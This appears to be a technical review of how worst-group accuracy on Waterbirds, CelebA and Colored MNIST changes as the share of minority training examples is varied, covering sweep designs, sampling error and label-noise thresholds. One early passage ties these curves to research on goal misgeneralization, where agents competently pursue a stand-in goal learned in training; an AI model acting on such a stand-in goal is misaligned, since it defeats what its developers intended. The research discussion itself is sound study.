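# How worst-group accuracy changes with the share of minority examples on Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST

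## What is varied and what is measured

An image classifier learns to sort pictures into classes from labelled examples. If most examples of a class share an incidental feature, the classifier can score well in training by relying on that feature, and then fail on pictures that lack it. Researchers call the feature a shortcut and its link with the label a spurious correlation. To find how many counterexamples a classifier needs before it stops relying on the shortcut, they vary the share of training pictures in which relying on the shortcut would give the wrong class, train a new classifier at each share, and plot its accuracy on the kind of picture it handles worst.

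The standard test case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. A mallard pasted onto a bamboo forest is labeled "waterbird" because the label depends on the bird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against an ocean or a lake and 95% of landbirds against a forest, so a classifier that used only the background would be right 95% of the time but would call this mallard a landbird.

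The bird is the core feature, the part of the input that the label is meant to depend on. The background is the spurious feature, which agrees with the label in most training examples but is not what the label means. Both terms are common, and *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) uses them in this sense. A group consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives this definition for any number of classes. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. The mallard in the bamboo is a minority example, an example whose spurious feature disagrees with its label. Many papers call these examples "bias-conflicting" instead. The minority fraction is the share of minority examples in the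 training set. On Waterbirds it is 5%.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest test accuracy of any group. Some papers report worst-group error, which is 100% minus worst-group accuracy. Average accuracy is measured over all test examples, but on Waterbirds it needs a correction because the training and test sets have different group proportions. Only 5% of waterbirds in the training set are on land, and a test set with the same proportions would have about 64 waterbirds on land, too few to estimate accuracy well. Sagawa and colleagues therefore split each class evenly between the two backgrounds in the test set, then computed average accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training set.

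Average accuracy depends a good deal on how the groups are weighted. In *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained an ordinary network on Waterbirds and measured 99.6% accuracy on landbirds on land, 88.5% on landbirds on water, 92.5% on waterbirds on water and 58.1% on waterbirds on land. The average is 97.1% if each group is weighted by its share of the training set, about 90% if every test image counts equally, and 84.7% if every group counts equally. The worst-group accuracy is 58.1% whichever weights are used. When the minority share is varied, weights based on the training set change at every step, so the average can change even if no group's accuracy does.

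Such curves also interest researchers who study goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) treats spurious correlations in image classification as cases of this problem, such as a classifier that was supposed to detect wolves but detected snow instead. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues ran the equivalent sweep on agents in mazes, varying the share of training mazes in which the intended goal and its stand-in call for different behaviour.

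### The makeup of the datasets

Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, has 162,770. In CelebA, the label is hair colour (blond or dark) and the spurious feature is gender. The table gives the training counts.

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share of all images | Share of its class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 95.0% |
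| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 95.0% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 5.0% |
| CelebA | Dark-haired women | 71,629 | 44.0% | 51.7% |
| CelebA | Dark-haired men | 66,874 | 41.1% | 48.3% |
| CelebA | Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% | 94.3% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 1,387 | 0.85% | 5.7% |

The Waterbirds counts follow Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, and the CelebA counts follow Yi and colleagues. For Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues instead list the four sizes in an order that makes waterbirds on water the largest group, and Yi and colleagues swap the two waterbird groups. The 95% rule shows which assignment is right.

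On Waterbirds, background correlates with bird type in both classes. The 240 images that break the correlation (184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land) make up 5% of the training set and 5% of each class. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, so waterbirds on land are the smallest group, and they usually have the worst accuracy.

CelebA is imbalanced in a different way, because only the blond class is correlated with gender. Dark-haired people divide almost evenly between women and men. In the training set, 98% of men have dark hair, but only 24% of women are blond. A classifier that labeled every woman blond would get all 71,629 dark-haired women wrong, so the useful shortcut is only that men are not blond. Here "minority examples" means the blond men, although a strict reading of the definition would also include the dark-haired women and raise the minority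 fraction to 45%. Blond men make up 0.85% of all images and 5.7% of images of blond people, and both figures are reported as the minority fraction.

Blond men also make up less than 1% of the test set, so a classifier could misclassify every one and lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy.

Colored MNIST has several versions. All add colour as the spurious feature to MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, and keep the digit's shape as the core feature. Some versions keep all ten digits and give each its own colour. Others merge the digits into two classes with two colours, and some of these also flip a share of the labels at random, so even a model that identifies every shape correctly makes errors. Yi and colleagues built a ten-digit version with twenty colours, in which each digit has one colour for the stroke and another for the background.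 They reported overall accuracy on two test sets, one with random colours and one with a different fixed colour scheme. This is a reasonable measure of reliance on colour, but it isn't worst-group accuracy because it averages over digits and colours.

### The training procedures

Standard training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over the training set, where loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. On Waterbirds, 73% of the training examples are landbirds on land and about 1% are waterbirds on land, so classifying the waterbirds on land correctly lowers the average loss only slightly.

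Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by the inverse of its group's share. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, write the objective as the average of

$$\frac{1}{\hat p_g}\,\ell(w;(x,y)),$$

where $\hat p_g$ is the fraction of training examples in group $g$ and $\ell$ is the loss of the model $w$ on input $x$ with label $y$. Every group then counts equally. On Waterbirds one waterbird on land weighs as much as 62 landbirds on land.

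Subsampling reaches the same balance by discarding examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. This leaves only 224 of 4,795 Waterbirds images (four groups of 56) and 5,548 of 162,770 CelebA images (four groups of 1,387).

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. It shifts weight towards a group only while the model is doing badly on it, whereas reweighting fixes the weights in advance from the group sizes.

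Last-layer retraining, or deep feature reweighting (DFR), starts with a network trained in the standard way. It keeps the network's features and refits only the final linear layer, which turns features into a class, on a small group-balanced dataset. Kirichenko and colleagues use held-out images for this dataset.

All four alternatives to standard training require group labels for at least part of the data. How well they work also depends on whether the network is overparameterized, meaning large enough to fit every training example. Such a network can reach nearly zero training loss on every group, however the examples are weighted, and still do badly on new minority examples.

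### How a sweep is built, and what "95%" means

Raising the minority fraction also changes either the number of majority examples or the size of the training set. One design holds the total fixed and replaces majority examples with minority ones. In their 2020 simulations, Sagawa and colleagues kept 3,000 training points throughout and varied the majority fraction, so a majority fraction of 0.9 leaves 300 minority points. Yi and colleagues likewise kept 60,000 digits at every setting. The other design holds the majority examples fixed and adds minority examples.

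The two designs hardly differ when the minority fraction is low. On Waterbirds, which has 4,555 majority training images, a minority fraction of 10% takes 480 minority images if the total is fixed at 4,795, and 506 if minority images are added to the full majority set. At 50%, the designs take about 2,400 and 4,555 minority images, and the classifier trained with added images sees nearly twice as many images overall. Both designs change the number of minority examples along with their share.

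The dataset also limits the choice. Waterbirds images are composites, so researchers can generate them with any share of minority examples. Kirichenko and colleagues, for example, rebuilt the dataset with 50%, 95% and 100% of birds on the matching background. CelebA consists of photographs, so researchers can't add blond men in the same way. Making men half of the blond class at its present size would take about 12,100 blond men, and the training set has 1,387. Researchers who use only the existing images have to discard blond women to raise the share of men, or discard blond men to lower it. Discarding blond women also shrinks the blond class, which changes the balance between blond and dark hair unless dark-haired images are discarded too.

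The minority share can be varied in both classes or in only one. Five percent of one class is fewer images than 5% of the whole dataset, and how many fewer depends on the size of the class. Random recolouring can also make the stated share differ from the actual one. Yi and colleagues describe their Colored MNIST mixtures by the share of digits that follow the colour rule and colour the rest at random, but a random colour sometimes matches the rule. If an image's two colours are chosen independently and uniformly, a setting of 95% leaves 4.95% of images with at least one wrong colour and 4.05% with both wrong.

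So a paper that reports "95% correlation" may have any of the following doses in mind.

| What the 95% describes | Minority examples as a share of all training images |
|---|---|
| Images in each class whose spurious feature matches the label | 5% |
| Images in the blond class only, at CelebA's class sizes | 0.75% |
| Images that follow a ten-colour rule, the rest coloured at random | 4.5% |
| Images that follow a two-colour rule, the rest coloured at random | 2.5% |
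| The correlation coefficient between a two-valued label and a two-valued spurious feature, both evenly split | 2.5% |

The last row is calculated by coding the label and the spurious feature as +1 or −1. If they disagree in a fraction $p$ of the examples, their correlation is $1-2p$, so a correlation of 0.95 means $p = 0.025$. The rows differ by a factor of almost seven, which is easily enough to make two consistent experiments seem contradictory on the steep part of a curve.

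### Smooth, saturating and threshold-shaped curves

Worst-group accuracy might rise smoothly with the minority fraction, with each additional percentage point of minority examples adding a similar amount. It might saturate, rising quickly at first and then flattening. Or it might stay low up to some minority fraction and jump there, because training then produces a model that relies on the core feature instead of the spurious one. We use "threshold" only for this last case, so a steep curve does not necessarily have one.

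The horizontal axis can blur the distinction. Consider an invented curve,

$$A(p) = 95 - \frac{60}{1+p},$$

with the minority fraction $p$ and the accuracy $A$ both in percent. It starts at 35% when there are no minority examples and reaches about 40% at $p = 0.1$, 65% at $p = 1$, 80% at $p = 3$, 90% at $p = 10$ and 94% at $p = 50$. On a linear axis this is a textbook saturating curve: most of the rise happens in a sliver at the left edge, followed by a long plateau. On a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width, the same numbers trace an S. The curve is nearly flat below 0.1%, climbs through the region around 1%, and is nearly flat again above 10%. A reader would be tempted to say that something happens at 1%. Nothing does. The formula has no special point there beyond the halfway mark, and each extra minority example buys less than the one before, all the way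 along.

In their maze experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of goal-distinguishing mazes from 0.001% to 10% and plotted the results on a logarithmic axis, with a break so that zero could appear. With ordinary training on a fixed mix of mazes, they report a threshold below which performance falls, at around 10% in two of their environments and as low as 1% in the third. "Threshold" may be a fair description for their purpose, which was to locate where training starts to fail. But performance also falls at low shares on a saturating curve, so the word alone doesn't establish a jump.

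Zero needs separate treatment on any axis. With no minority examples, the training data contain nothing that favours the core feature over the spurious one, so the outcome depends on which feature the network finds easier to learn and on what it learned before. A large difference in worst-group accuracy between 0% and 5% could therefore reflect a jump at the first few examples, a smooth rise, or something in between. Only measurements at more minority shares within that range can distinguish these cases. If the rise spreads out over the new points, the curve is just steep. A threshold is the better description if the rise stays between two neighbouring shares however close they get.

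Averaging over repeated runs can also hide a threshold. If worst-group accuracy jumps abruptly in each run, but at a slightly different share of minority examples because of the random starting point, the mean over runs will rise gradually. The jump would be visible only in the individual runs, which would form one cluster at low accuracy and another at high accuracy.

### Sampling error

All of this assumes that the points on the curve are accurate, and worst-group accuracy is a noisy quantity, since it usually comes from the smallest group. If a classifier's measured accuracy on $n$ test images is $a$, the usual 95% interval is

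$$a \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

CelebA's test set contains 180 blond men, so a worst-group accuracy of 60% on them has a 95% confidence interval of about ±7 points. Waterbirds has 642 waterbirds on land in its test set because the backgrounds are split evenly, and an accuracy of 70% on them has an interval of about ±3.5 points. On Colored MNIST, an accuracy of 90% has an interval of ±0.6 points across all 10,000 test digits, or roughly ±2 points for a single digit class.

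If the errors at two points on a CelebA curve are independent, a difference of less than about 10 percentage points could be chance. The true margin is somewhat smaller, because the classifiers along one curve are normally tested on the same 180 blond men, and a photograph that is hard for one classifier is probably hard for another. Averaging over several training runs reduces the randomness from training, but it adds no new blond men to the test set. Small kinks in a CelebA curve are therefore weak evidence of a threshold, however many runs are averaged.

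Taking the minimum over groups also biases the result slightly downward. When two groups are equally accurate, the lower of their two measured accuracies tends to fall below the true value. For two Waterbirds groups of 642 examples each, both with a true accuracy of 90%, the expected shortfall is about two thirds of a percentage point. This bias matters mostly when the training set is nearly balanced, because the groups' accuracies are then similar.

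Differences between laboratories can be far larger than any of this. At the same nominal 95%, using standard training and the same type of network, Sagawa and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% on Waterbirds in 2019, and Kirichenko and colleagues measured 73.8% on their rebuilt version. Sampling error on 642 images cannot plausibly explain a gap of nearly 14 points, so most of it must come from the training settings or the rebuilt images. This is a good reason not to join points from different papers into one curve.

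## Sweeps of the minority fraction on Waterbirds and CelebA

Two laboratories can differ by 14 points at the same nominal setting, so the most useful curves are those that one team measured in full with one network and one training recipe. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2023) did this for both datasets in *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling*. They were testing a way to repair a network after training, and used standard training as the baseline. They built six versions of each dataset, in which the spurious feature agrees with the label 70, 80, 90, 95, 99 or 100% of the time, and trained a new classifier on each version.

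The classifier was a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, already trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. Ghaznavi and colleagues' version of Waterbirds, unlike the original, has as many waterbirds as landbirds. They kept about 865 images in each majority group and changed only the number of minority images. Their 95% version has 45 landbirds on water and 45 waterbirds on land in a training set of 1,820. On CelebA, they kept 18,260 blond women throughout, varied the number of blond men, and matched the blond class with an equal number of dark-haired people, about half of them men.

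| Minority fraction | Waterbirds: minority images | Waterbirds: worst group | Waterbirds: mean | CelebA: blond men | CelebA: worst group | CelebA: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 733 | 84.4% | 93.1% | 7,825 | 62.2% | 93.6% |
| 20% | 416 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 4,565 | 62.2% | 92.8% |
| 10% | 200 | 76.4% | 88.1% | 2,028 | 61.1% | 92.7% |
| 5% | 90 | 71.3% | 85.6% | 961 | 57.2% | 93.3% |
| 1% | 17 | 48.7% | 75.7% | 184 | 45.6% | 93.3% |
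| 0% | 0 | 30.3% | 66.8% | 0 | 40.0% | 93.2% |

The minority fraction in the table is 100% minus the stated correlation. On Waterbirds, it is the share of minority images in each class and approximately their share of the whole training set. On CelebA, it is the share of men in the blond class only. Blond people make up half of the training set, so blond men are 15% of all images in the first row and 0.5% in the fifth.

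Ghaznavi and colleagues label the second accuracy figure a mean over groups, but on CelebA it must be a mean over test photographs. If one of the four groups is at 40%, an equally weighted mean of the groups is at most 85%, and the table has 93.2%. Blond men are too small a share of the test photographs to affect the mean much, so it moved by less than one point, with no clear trend, while worst-group accuracy fell by 22 points. On Waterbirds, where the test set is evenly split, the mean fell from 93.1% to 66.8%.

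In the bottom row, the classifier trained with no minority examples still got 30.3% of its worst group right. A classifier that used only the background would have got every minority bird wrong, so this one evidently used the bird to some extent, perhaps because the network had already learned from ImageNet what birds look like.

### How steep the curves are

The slope can be expressed as the points of worst-group accuracy gained per extra percentage point of minority examples, or as the points lost each time the minority fraction halves.

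| Interval | Waterbirds: per percentage point | Waterbirds: per halving | CelebA: per percentage point | CelebA: per halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 30% | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.7 | 7.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 5% to 10% | 1.0 | 5.1 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| 1% to 5% | 5.6 | 9.7 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| 0% to 1% | 18.4 | undefined | 5.6 | undefined |

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rises very steeply with the minority share below 5% and barely changes above 20%. The first 17 minority images raised it by 18.4 points, about one point per image, while the last 317 raised it by one point in total.

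Worst-group accuracy falls more evenly when measured per halving of the minority share. It fell 7.1 points from 20% to 10%, 5.1 points from 10% to 5%, and an average of 9.7 points per halving between 5% and 1%. The decline is still steepest below 5%, but it is well under twice as steep there as between 20% and 10%. Measured per percentage point of minority share, it is eight times as steep (5.6 points against 0.7), so much of the apparent steepness comes from using that scale.

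Ghaznavi and colleagues fitted no formula to these numbers, but a smooth one is easy to find. With $p$ as the minority fraction in percent, the curves

$$A_{\text{Waterbirds}}(p) = 88 - \frac{58}{1+p/2}, \qquad A_{\text{CelebA}}(p) = 64 - \frac{24}{1+p/2}$$

come close to all twelve values. The first misses by 2.0 points at 10% and by less than 0.7 elsewhere. The second misses by 2.4 points at 1% and by about one point or less elsewhere. Neither formula contains a threshold, and both have completed half of their rise at a minority fraction of 2%. That agreement shouldn't be taken too seriously. Three adjustable constants can do a lot with six points, and on CelebA 2% of the blond class is only 1% of the training set.

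A single threshold can't account for the whole rise in worst-group accuracy on either dataset. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rises by 54 points across the sweep, and the largest step between neighbouring versions is 22.6 points, from 1% to 5%. A single jump could therefore explain little more than two fifths of the rise, with the rest spread over at least three other intervals. On CelebA, the largest step, also from 1% to 5%, is about half of the total rise of 22 points. Although a smooth curve fits the data, a jump between 1% and 5% on top of a gradual rise remains possible on both datasets, because there are no measurements at 2, 3 or 4%.

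The sweep values have no error bars, and each point probably comes from a single training run. Every CelebA worst-group value corresponds to a whole number of photographs out of the 180 of blond men in the test set (112, 112, 110, 103, 82 and 72), which would rarely happen six times in a row if the values were averages over several runs. Related experiments give a rough idea of how much repeated runs would vary. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.4 points over three runs for five ways of correcting a shortcut on the original Waterbirds. Sampling error adds a further ±3 to ±4 points to each Waterbirds value.

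Given noise of that size, the drop from 71.3% to 48.7% is certainly real, the 5.1-point drop from 10% to 5% is borderline, and the difference between 83.4% and 84.4% is too small to interpret. Accuracy at the low end probably varies more than the standard deviations suggest, because the 1% version of Waterbirds has only eight waterbirds on land and nine landbirds on water. A different draw of those 17 images might well have given a noticeably different result.

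*On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021) measured detection errors rather than worst-group accuracy, but its results show how much runs can vary. The paper trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on Waterbirds four times at each of three minority fractions, 50, 30 and 10%. It then measured how often a detector based on the network's outputs accepted land and water scenes containing neither kind of bird as ordinary bird pictures, with the detector set to accept 95% of real ones. The rate was 59.9% at a minority fraction of 50%, 74.2% at 30% and 74.4% at 10%, with standard deviations of 12 to 13 points. For photographs of house numbers, the rates were 15.3, 25.5 and 43.9%. Detection was worse at the lower minority fractions in both cases. The error rate for land and water scenes barely changed between 30% and 10%, while the rate for house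 numbers kept rising, but the results vary too much between runs to draw firm conclusions about the shape of either trend.

### Why CelebA levels off at 62%

Worst-group accuracy on CelebA stops rising at 62.2%, 22 points below Waterbirds at the same minority fraction. When men make up 30% of the blond training examples, the classifier still gets more than a third of blond men wrong. If it relies less on gender as counterexamples accumulate, something else must be keeping the accuracy down.

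The size of the test group is the easiest explanation to check. The sampling error is ±7 points, so a different set of blond men could have put the plateau at 55% or 69%, but is unlikely to have put it at 84%. The small group does make it hard to tell whether the plateau is flat. The values at 10% and 30% differ by only two photographs, but the true difference could be several points.

Label noise is a more serious candidate, but it can't impose a ceiling anywhere near 62%. Ghaznavi and colleagues noticed that some of CelebA's hair labels are wrong. If 38% of the test photographs labeled "blond man" really showed dark-haired men, a perfect classifier would score 62% on that group. But other training methods do far better with the same labels. The best method in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) reached 87.8% on CelebA's worst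 group, and Ghaznavi and colleagues got up to 86.7% by retraining only the last layer of their own networks.

Ambiguous hair labels may still contribute to the errors on blond men. The last-layer retraining that raised worst-group accuracy also lowered mean accuracy by roughly five to six points at minority fractions of 20% and 30%, which suggests that the new classifiers labeled more borderline hair as blond. Where hair is light brown and the annotator's choice was close to arbitrary, this can raise accuracy on blond men and lower it on dark-haired people. Standard training does little to encourage that trade-off, because blond men remain a minority of the training set throughout the sweep.

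A third possible explanation is CelebA's one-sided correlation. A rule that called every woman blond and every man dark-haired would be right for 74% of the training images in the 0% version of CelebA and 59% in the 30% version. On Waterbirds, the corresponding rule for backgrounds would be right for 100% and 70%. The CelebA shortcut is much less accurate, which helps explain why the CelebA curve starts higher, at 40% instead of 30%, and has less room to rise. But a weaker shortcut should also make the classifier more accurate on blond men when counterexamples are plentiful, so it doesn't explain why the curve levels off at a lower accuracy.

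*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares correction methods under scarce data, and also directly tests whether it matters if only one class has a small minority. It uses two training sets of 800 CelebA photographs each, half of them of blond people. In the symmetric set, 2% of each class breaks the link between hair colour and gender. In the asymmetric set, only the blond class has a 2% minority, and the other class is split evenly between men and women. Each minority group has eight photographs. A ResNet-18 trained from random weights reached a worst-group accuracy of 38.2% with the symmetric set and 40.6% with the asymmetric one.

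The minority group in their test set has 165 photographs, so the two results correspond to 63 and 67 correct answers. A difference of four photographs is too small to show whether one-sidedness matters for the worst group. The average accuracy over the four groups rose from 72.7% to 76.2%, as expected when a second group stops being a minority. Both worst-group values are close to the 40.0% that Ghaznavi and colleagues measured with no blond men at all. This agreement makes sense because a training set with eight blond men is not very different from one with none, but the networks and the sizes of the training sets differ too much for it to count as a replication.

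The most plausible explanation of the flat part is that Ghaznavi and colleagues used the same photographs several times, though this is an inference from the training counts. CelebA's training set contains only 1,387 blond men, but the versions with minority fractions of 10, 20 and 30% have 2,028, 4,565 and 7,825, not counting the further photographs set aside for retraining the last layer. If the inference is right, and if four fifths of the available men went into the main training set, each of about 1,110 photographs appears roughly twice in the 10% version and seven times in the 30% version.

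In that case, the CelebA sweep adds new photographs of blond men only up to a minority fraction of about 5%. From 10% upwards, it gives more weight to almost the same photographs, since repeating a photograph seven times affects the average loss just as multiplying its loss by seven would. A network that already classifies those photographs correctly in training learns little from seeing them more often. The curve flattens between 5% and 10%, about where the new photographs run out. The Waterbirds curve, which has no such limit, keeps rising until 20%.

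A cleaner sweep would discard blond women instead of repeating images of blond men. With 1,110 men, a 30% version would need about 2,590 women, so the dataset would be much smaller. If worst-group accuracy still stayed near 62%, the cause would have to be something about blond men or their labels. If it rose, the plateau was an artefact of repetition. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations, so the CelebA values at 10% and above are weak evidence about how additional counterexamples affect a classifier.

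### Other shortcuts in the same photographs

CelebA annotates 40 attributes for every face, so researchers can use the same photographs with a different label and shortcut. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, made age the label ("old" or "young") and gender the spurious feature. They selected photographs so that there were $n$ times as many old men as young men and $n$ times as many young women as old women, and varied $n$ from 1 to 8. A ratio of $n$ corresponds to a minority fraction of $1/(n+1)$, so the sweep runs from 50% down to 11%. Both classes have a minority here, and the researchers set the ratio by filtering photographs, so the problem of missing faces doesn't arise in the same way.

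Accuracy on the minority groups fell as the ratio of majority to minority examples grew. This happened at minority fractions where the hair-colour curve is flat and the Waterbirds curve has only begun to bend. The most detailed results are for a ratio of 4, or a minority fraction of 20%. Over five runs, a ResNet-18 correctly classified 91.5% of young women and 90.4% of old men, but only 56.8% of young men and 54.2% of old women, with standard deviations of one point or less. Accuracy for old women was thus barely above chance, at a minority fraction that gave 83.4% on Waterbirds.

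Jain and colleagues also measured how systematic the errors were. For each class, they trained a linear classifier to predict which photographs the network would get wrong, using a general-purpose description of each image. The predictions became more accurate as the correlation grew stronger. This complements the accuracy figures, because errors caused only by the difficulty of the task would be harder to predict from one consistent pattern.

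The network's errors were uneven across gender even on the unmodified CelebA, where age and gender are only mildly correlated. Women make up 39.5% of the people labeled old but 55.0% of the errors in that class, and men make up 31.6% of the people labeled young but 57.1% of the errors. If both percentages refer to the same photographs, the error rate for old women was nearly twice that for old men, and the rate for young men was nearly three times that for young women. Some of that gap may arise because age is harder to judge for certain faces, which changing the minority fraction would not fix.

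Delzer and Bender report the opposite extreme. They stamped a watermark on every CelebA photograph, made smiling the label, and correlated it with the watermark's opacity. With the same 2% minority share, number of photographs and type of network as in their hair-colour experiment, worst-group accuracy was 7.3% in the symmetric version and 1.0% in the asymmetric one. Sampling error is negligible because each test group has 4,850 photographs. In the asymmetric version, the network classified all its training photographs correctly, including the eight from the minority group, but misclassified nearly every new photograph from that group.

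Delzer and Bender attribute the contrast to the complexity of the shortcut. A watermark is a single mark in a fixed corner, while gender must be inferred from beard, hairstyle, chin, eyebrows and make-up. This explanation is plausible and agrees with other work showing that networks tend to rely on simple features. But the comparison also changes the label, and a smile may be harder to learn from 800 photographs than hair colour. A difficult core feature would push the result in the same direction as an easy spurious one.

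### Whether equal fractions make equally hard tasks

These results suggest that the same minority fraction, whether 2% or 20%, can make a spurious correlation more harmful on one task than on another. Bell and colleagues measured this difference. They name three factors that should determine how much trouble a spurious correlation causes: how often the spurious feature and the label occur together (the only factor the minority fraction describes), how easily a network can learn the spurious feature, and how easily it can learn the label.

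Their measure compares two copies of a network. One, $M_{ERM}$, goes through standard training. The other, $M_{RW}$, goes through training with reweighting, which penalizes reliance on the shortcut. The difficulty due to the spurious correlation is

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y^{WG} \mid X^{WG}, M_{RW})}{P(Y^{WG} \mid X^{WG}, M_{ERM})},$$

where $X^{WG}$ are the test images of the worst group, $Y^{WG}$ are their labels, and $P$ is the probability that a network assigns to those labels. If reweighting makes the correct labels of the worst group much more probable, $K$ is large. If it makes no difference, $K$ is zero.

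Bell and colleagues checked the measure with sweeps on both datasets. They generated new versions of Waterbirds with stronger and weaker correlations, and drew subsamples of CelebA with a fixed total size. $K$ rose with the strength of the correlation in both. This supports the direction of the effect in the sweep by Ghaznavi and colleagues, which had a different design because the size of the training set changed along with the minority fraction. It isn't evidence for the shape of the effect, because $K$ is a ratio of likelihoods and may bend where accuracy doesn't.

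The more informative experiment kept the fractions fixed. Bell and colleagues built a dataset, Animals vs. Plants, with exactly the same four group sizes as Waterbirds. The label is animal or plant, and the supposed shortcut is whether the photograph comes from Asia or Europe. Any statistic computed from the group counts alone, such as the minority fraction or the mutual information between label and shortcut, is therefore the same for both datasets. Yet $K$ is 1.32 for Waterbirds and 0.22 for Animals vs. Plants, because the region is very hard to detect in the photographs. A linear classifier on the features of a pretrained network could guess the continent no better than chance, although it could easily tell animals from plants.

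Citybirds, a second copy of Waterbirds, served as a control. It has the same group sizes but puts the birds in front of urban and rural scenes, which are about as easy to recognise as land and water, and its $K$ is again 1.32. $K$ fell when Bell and colleagues added noise to the backgrounds of Waterbirds and rose when they added noise to the birds. The share of minority examples stayed the same in all of these cases.

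CelebA has a $K$ of 2.39, well above that of Waterbirds, although the minority fractions within the class are almost equal (5.7% and 5%). By this measure CelebA is the harder task, which fits the lower worst-group accuracy that Ghaznavi and colleagues found at every minority fraction from 1% upwards. The higher $K$ fits less well with Delzer and Bender's account, in which gender is a complicated and therefore relatively harmless shortcut. The two are compatible if gender is easy to learn for a pretrained ResNet-50, which Bell and colleagues used, and hard for a ResNet-18 trained from random weights on 800 photographs. The difficulty of a shortcut would then depend on the network as much as on the dataset.

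$K$ is an imperfect scale for comparing datasets because it measures only the part of the damage that reweighting can undo. Replacing reweighting with group DRO hardly changed the values (the correlation between the two versions was 0.97), but both methods use the same group labels, and a dataset on which neither helps will get a low $K$ however badly standard training does. Bell and colleagues' version of Colored MNIST has a $K$ of only 0.80, lower than that of Waterbirds, even though its group accuracies under standard training vary much more, with a standard deviation of 35.7 points against 12.7.

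## Sweeps on Colored MNIST, with and without label noise

Several datasets are called Colored MNIST, and they differ in whether an ideal classifier with unlimited data would ever rely on colour. On some, it would rely on colour while counterexamples are scarce and switch to shape once their share passes a threshold, while on others it would use shape however rare they are. This depends on whether some labels are wrong, and on whether colour is correlated with the assigned labels, including the wrong ones, or with the true digits.

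### The versions

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced the original Colored MNIST in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) to test a training method that compares several datasets. They merged the digits 0 to 4 into one class and 5 to 9 into another, then flipped each label with a probability of 25%. They then coloured each digit red or green so that, in the training sets, colour usually matched the resulting label. Colour disagrees with this label in 10% of one training set, 20% of the other and 90% of the test set. Their method can use the difference between 10% and 20% to detect that colour is unreliable. Standard training pools the two equally large training sets, so its minority fraction is 15%.

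A classifier that uses only shape reaches 75% accuracy on this test set, because a quarter of the labels do not match the digit (*Fishr*, 2021).

Later studies changed most of these settings. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) kept all ten digits as separate classes, gave each its own colour and flipped no labels. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) kept the original's two training sets but varied the share of flipped labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a version with flipped labels for its main comparison and one without for a sweep.

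| Study | Classes | Flipped labels | Minority fraction in training | Accuracy reported on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arjovsky and colleagues | 2 | 25% | 10% and 20%, pooled 15% | Reversed colours |
| Qiao and Low | 2 | 0 to 25% | 10% and 20%, pooled 15% | Reversed colours |
| Jo and colleagues, main comparison | 2 | 25% | 20% | Worst group, and average on reversed colours |
| Jo and colleagues, sweep | 2 | None | 1 to 20% | Worst group |
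| Liu and colleagues | 10 | None | 0.5 to 5% | All groups equally |

The accuracy measure, listed in the last column, greatly affects the results. A classifier that uses only colour has a worst-group accuracy of 0% on every version. It scores 10% on a test set with reversed colours, where one image in ten still follows the training rule. On a balanced test set, it scores 50% with two colours and 10% with ten.

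### The threshold that label noise creates

Suppose that a share $\eta$ of the labels contradicts the digit, that colour disagrees with the final label in a share $e$ of the images, and that for any given label the two kinds of disagreement occur independently. If shape and colour point to the same class, there is nothing to choose between. If they conflict, one of them is right. Shape is right and colour wrong in a share $(1-\eta)e$ of all images, and colour is right and shape wrong in a share $\eta(1-e)$. The best predictor, meaning the rule with the highest accuracy on unlimited data from the training distribution, goes with whichever case is more common. It follows shape if

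$$(1-\eta)\,e > \eta\,(1-e), \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad e > \eta.$$

With 25% of labels flipped, the best predictor therefore follows colour if $e$ is below 25% and shape if it is above. (Far beyond the range of interest, at $e > 75\%$, colour becomes informative again in reverse.)

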